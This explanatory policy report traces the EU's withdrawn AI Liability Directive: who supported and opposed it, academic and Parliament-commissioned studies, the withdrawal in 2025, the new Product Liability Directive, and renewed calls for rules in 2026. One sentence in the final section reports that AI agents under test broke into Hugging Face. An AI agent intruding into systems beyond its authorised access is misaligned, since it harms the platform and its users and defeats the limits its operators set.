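Cuatrecasas specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act. The proposal's lists of breaches relied on the duties in sections 2 and 3. If the EU had adopted the directive in mid-2025, with two years for transposition, national courts would have started applying it in mid-2027, before any of those duties took effect. A rejected applicant could not have proved that a provider had breached them. A court might have accepted a breach of national law instead, since Article 4(2) referred to providers "subject to" the Act's requirements, but the proposal had no transitional rule for this situation. The court could still have ordered disclosure, but the Act would not yet have required the provider to keep the records the applicant needed.

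## Who supported and opposed the proposal, and why it was withdrawn

Most of the groups whose views Madiega collected wanted the proposal changed. Consumer and civil society groups welcomed new liability rules but thought the proposed ones too weak, while technology industry associations thought them too costly. Madiega calls the selection a flavour of the debate rather than a full account, so it doesn't show how many organisations held each view.

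### Groups that wanted more help for victims

BEUC, the main European consumer association, objected that consumers would still have to prove that the operator was at fault. It argued that AI systems are too opaque and complex for anyone to use the right to compensation in practice. The Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wanted victims not to have to prove fault. Their alternatives were close to what the Parliament had requested in 2020. Madiega does not report which rule BEUC preferred.

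| | High-risk AI systems | Other AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | The victim proves fault, with help from disclosure orders and the presumption of causality | The victim proves fault, and the presumption applies only if causation is excessively difficult to prove |
| Parliament (2020) | Strict liability | The operator must disprove fault |
| Future of Life Institute | Strict liability, which would also cover general-purpose AI | The operator must disprove fault |
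| Ada Lovelace Institute | Strict liability | Complete reversal of the burden of proof |

The Future of Life Institute also wanted EU law to specify the kinds of damage that victims could claim compensation for, including immaterial harm such as discrimination, and which companies in the supply chain would be liable. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot might then have known whom to sue without first seeking documents from every company involved.

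The Commission had already rejected a general reversal of the burden of proof because it feared this would harm innovation, and it had deferred the question of strict liability to the review. It proposed a presumption of causality instead, but this would have helped claimants only once fault was established, and BEUC complained that consumers could not prove fault. Disclosure orders would have eased that problem for high-risk systems, but the Commission had no good reply for other systems, such as an ordinary shopping assistant.

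### Groups that feared costs and disclosure

The App Association, which represents app developers, expected the proposal to lead to more claims and higher insurance costs, which would hurt small firms most. It also urged the Commission to reconsider making developers disclose confidential information. The Developers Alliance, another software industry group, thought the proposal rested on a faulty "presumption of harm" and would deter entrepreneurs and investors. If the group meant a legal presumption, the proposal contained none, because victims still had to prove their damage. CCIA, an association of computer and communications companies, warned more generally that excessive regulation would hold AI back.

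The Commission answered concerns about disclosure with the proportionality test and the protection of trade secrets in Article 3. It could answer concerns about cost with its own estimate that insurance premiums would rise slightly, though that estimate rested on poor data. Madiega reports no competing industry estimate.

MedTech Europe, which represents makers of medical technology, questioned the need for a separate directive on AI and considered the presumptions in Article 4 too broad. The overlap it saw with existing law was real for some claims, since a patient injured by a defective diagnostic device could already sue the manufacturer under product liability law. But she could not use that law against a hospital that had ignored the device's instructions, and the Commission intended the new directive for claims of that kind. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) asked for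 consistency with the AI Act, more safeguards for disclosure orders and stricter conditions for the presumption, all changes that negotiators could have made without abandoning the proposal. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, also objected to the link with the still unfinished AI Act.

### Academic criticism

The legal scholars Dheu, De Bruyne and Ducuing approved of much of the proposal in October 2022, including its narrow focus and the room it left for national law. But they warned that leaving this room could lead to different outcomes for similar claims in different countries. Judges would interpret "fault" and "duty of care" according to their own legal traditions, and would decide case by case whether a fault was "reasonably likely" to have influenced an AI system's output. They also wanted the text to distinguish more clearly between providers, users and defendants, and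 to address the money and technical expertise that victims would still need.

The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, supported the proposal and agreed that minimum harmonisation was the best approach. It too feared diverging interpretations and insisted on clear legal definitions.

Lodie, Celis and Karathanasis argued that a complex system can cause damage even when its user has met every duty of care. Clearer definitions would not have solved this problem. Suppose the maker and operator of a delivery robot have both done all that the law requires, and the robot still breaks a pedestrian's leg. A presumption about the effects of a fault cannot help her, because nobody is at fault. Only strict liability could, and the Commission had postponed deciding whether to introduce it.

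The same scholars criticised the proposal for leaving differences between countries. A person who suffered psychological harm from an AI system could have claimed compensation in some member states but not in others. If some countries had also kept strict liability for certain cases, companies would have lacked the legal certainty the Commission had promised.

Madiega's section on academic views also reports that "some experts" warn that providers would struggle to protect themselves against claims under several overlapping laws, which could substantially discourage innovation. The only source Madiega cites for this warning, in an endnote, is the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, part of an American business lobby. Readers who skip the endnotes may therefore mistake an industry position for independent scholarship.

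Madiega also describes an older debate about whether AI systems themselves could be liable. In 2017, the Parliament asked the Commission to explore a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. Critics objected that this would shield humans from the consequences of their conduct, and the 2022 proposal instead defined fault as a human act or omission.

### The 2024 study

The Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, which was responsible for the file, asked EPRS for a further assessment. The resulting study, *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules* (Hacker, 2024), criticised the Commission for leaving policy options unexplored and for cutting short its analysis of costs and benefits, especially those of strict liability. EPRS published it on 19 September 2024.

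MediaLaws' *Exploring the AI Liability Directive* describes in detail several gaps that Hacker found in the proposal's reliance on the AI Act's categories. The Act bans some uses of AI but punishes violations only with fines, and the proposal focused on high-risk systems. Hacker recommended strict liability for damage caused by banned systems, so that victims would need to prove only that deploying the system had caused the damage. Hacker's alternative was to presume both fault and causality without letting the company rebut either.

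Hacker also thought the high-risk category was too narrow, because it reflects risks to society and overlooks some serious risks to individuals. The study therefore proposed a category of "high-impact" systems, including general-purpose AI, which people can use for many tasks. Courts could have ordered disclosure about these systems. They could also have presumed causality if a provider had breached certain safety duties under the Act, such as evaluating its model or mitigating systemic risks.

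The most ambitious recommendation was to replace the directive with a regulation on liability for all software. Victims could then have obtained evidence about any program without a court first having to decide whether it counted as AI. MediaLaws criticized this plan because, for ordinary software, the presumption of causation would still have applied only if causation was "excessively difficult" to prove, and the proposal judged that difficulty by features such as autonomy and opacity, which much ordinary software lacks.

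Hacker wrote that strict liability in general could simplify compensation but might also reduce innovation and encourage vexatious lawsuits. MediaLaws complained that the study did not explain how to balance the benefit against these risks. Hacker still argued that the Commission should take account of the Parliament's 2020 request, according to Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*.

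### How the proposal failed

In June 2020 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, called on the Commission for concrete proposals on AI liability, but many governments disliked the one they received. Lawmakers suspended work on it until they had adopted the AI Act, and the Council's working party on civil law held only preliminary discussions. According to an MLex report cited by MediaLaws, governments including France, Italy and Denmark repeated their objections at a meeting on 11 November 2024. They complained that the text was too complex for victims, and some critics called for its withdrawal. Hungary, which then chaired the Council's meetings, had already circulated amendments that would have made the presumptions easier to use. Poland, which chaired next, expressed interest in continuing work on the proposal.

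The Parliament was also divided. In July 2024 Axel Voss, the member in charge of the proposal, was worried about overlap with the new product liability rules but saw enough "loopholes" in them to continue, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. At a committee debate in January 2025, a liberal member called the directive "profoundly unnecessary" and said many stakeholders knew of no case that existing law would fail to cover. The Social Democrats and the radical left supported the proposal, and Voss argued that it would bring together 27 different liability laws, according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*.

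The liberal member's point matched what Commission staff had conceded in 2022, that no court case had yet revealed the problem. But the lack of such cases is weak evidence that victims were well protected, because people who cannot obtain proof may never sue.

On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal. In the annexes to its work programme, *Anhänge zum Arbeitsprogramm der Kommission für 2025* (2025), it gave the reason as "no foreseeable agreement" and said it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach. It used the same sentence about a proposal on patents, so this was hardly a firm commitment to return to AI liability.

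Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of digital policy, gave the *Financial Times* a different explanation, saying that the EU wanted to become more competitive by cutting bureaucracy. The EU denied that it had acted under pressure from the Trump administration, according to a news report reposted as Kowatek's *Europe denies dropping AI liability rules under pressure from Trump*.

The Commission was making a prediction when it cited "no foreseeable agreement", because formal negotiations between the Parliament and the Council had not begun and Voss had not yet published a draft report. The governments' objections made the prediction plausible, but the Commission did not wait to see whether the Hungarian amendments or a position from the Parliament would change the governments' minds.

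Voss called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" that would leave European start-ups facing 27 national systems, ITPro reported in *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*. In an open letter, civil society organisations asked for a strong liability framework, according to Verfassungsblog (2025). The Brussels think tank CEPS also opposed the withdrawal, but its *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU's AI strategy* (2025) argued for a regulation instead of a revived directive.

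The Parliament's internal market committee, which had to give an opinion on the file, voted a week after the announcement to keep working on liability rules, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. On 20 May, however, it rejected the text by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. The committee considered a directive premature and unnecessary, and asked the Legal Affairs Committee to propose rejection. Until then, Voss had been planning a draft report for 4 June and a vote of the full Parliament in February 2026, according to the European Parliament's history of the file.

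The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025 and published it in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October, according to the Council of the European Union's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025). Parliament and the Council never agreed on a text.

Between those two dates, the Parliament published another study it had commissioned, Bertolini's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), which recommended strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim. According to MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025), Bertolini considered the Commission's original text worse than no legislation. The proposal's critics therefore included people who wanted much stronger rules as well as people who wanted none.

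The Parliament could still have challenged the withdrawal in court, but its Legal Affairs Committee decided against this by an overwhelming majority on 3 December 2025. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*, attributed the decision to firm opposition from the centre-right and to progressive members' fear of harming their case in another lawsuit.

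### What the new Product Liability Directive covers

The Commission proposed two liability laws in September 2022, but only the revised Product Liability Directive became law. The Parliament and the Council adopted it on 23 October 2024 as *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Member states must transpose it by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that companies market or put into service after that date. Older products remain under the 1985 rules.

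The new directive treats software as a product, which settles an old dispute. Like the Commission's draft, it covers death, personal injury, property damage and data loss, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. People cannot claim for damage to the defective product itself, and the directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, according to Parltrack's *2022/0302(COD) Liability for defective products*. The final text also excludes data used for professional purposes, whereas the Commission's draft excluded only data used exclusively for those purposes. A freelancer who keeps client records and family accounts in the same file may therefore have no claim if it is lost.

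Hacker listed several kinds of harm that the new directive leaves out, including discrimination, violations of other fundamental rights and purely financial loss. Companies cannot claim under it. The pedestrian with the broken leg could sue the maker of a defective delivery robot without proving carelessness. But if the robot worked properly and its operator had sent it down the wrong street, she would have to claim under national law. The job applicant rejected by biased software would have to rely on equality law and national liability rules. Neither woman would have the presumption of causality that the withdrawn proposal offered.

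### Calls to revive the rules

The dispute resumed in 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a debate of the full Parliament on 22 October, Socialist and Green members asked the Commission to propose liability rules again. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay for the damage. She wanted a new law that also covered the testing and development of AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

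Van Sparrentak's comparison fits the Product Liability Directive better than the withdrawn proposal, because that directive will treat defective software like a defective charger, while the proposal was based on fault.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full set of rules in the AI Act, parts of which had yet to take effect, and that more regulation would leave European developers further behind American and Chinese competitors. But Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the Act, noted that its fines can punish a company without compensating the victim. Opinion did not split strictly along party lines. Voss, also from the centre-right, proposed during the debate an international inspection regime for AI that would include liability requirements.

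Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal, saying that the Commission had supported the directive but had met "a big reluctance by the Council", and that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive already dealt with some aspects of liability (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). This account fits the governments' objections in 2024, but it leaves out the competitiveness argument that Virkkunen made when the Commission announced the withdrawal.

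Reviving the 2022 text would only partly meet the new demands. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that several members of the Parliament saw legal gaps where companies' experiments harm people or businesses. Under the withdrawn text, a European company hacked by an AI agent during a test could have used the presumption of causality if it proved a relevant fault and met the other conditions. But the disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems, and the text had no specific provisions on testing. The new Product Liability Directive would not help such a company.

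Members of the liberal group raised liability again on 10 November 2026, at a seminar on chatbots that children use for companionship. Renew Europe's *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026) treats the Commission's promised assessment as still open, and asks it to consider how easily families can get redress. These families may need a new directive less than the rejected job applicant does, since the product rules will cover death and medically recognised psychological harm. They would still have to prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Michael McNamara, an Irish member who spoke at the seminar, said that parents may see what a chatbot told their child but can hardly find out how the company designed it to respond to a child in distress.
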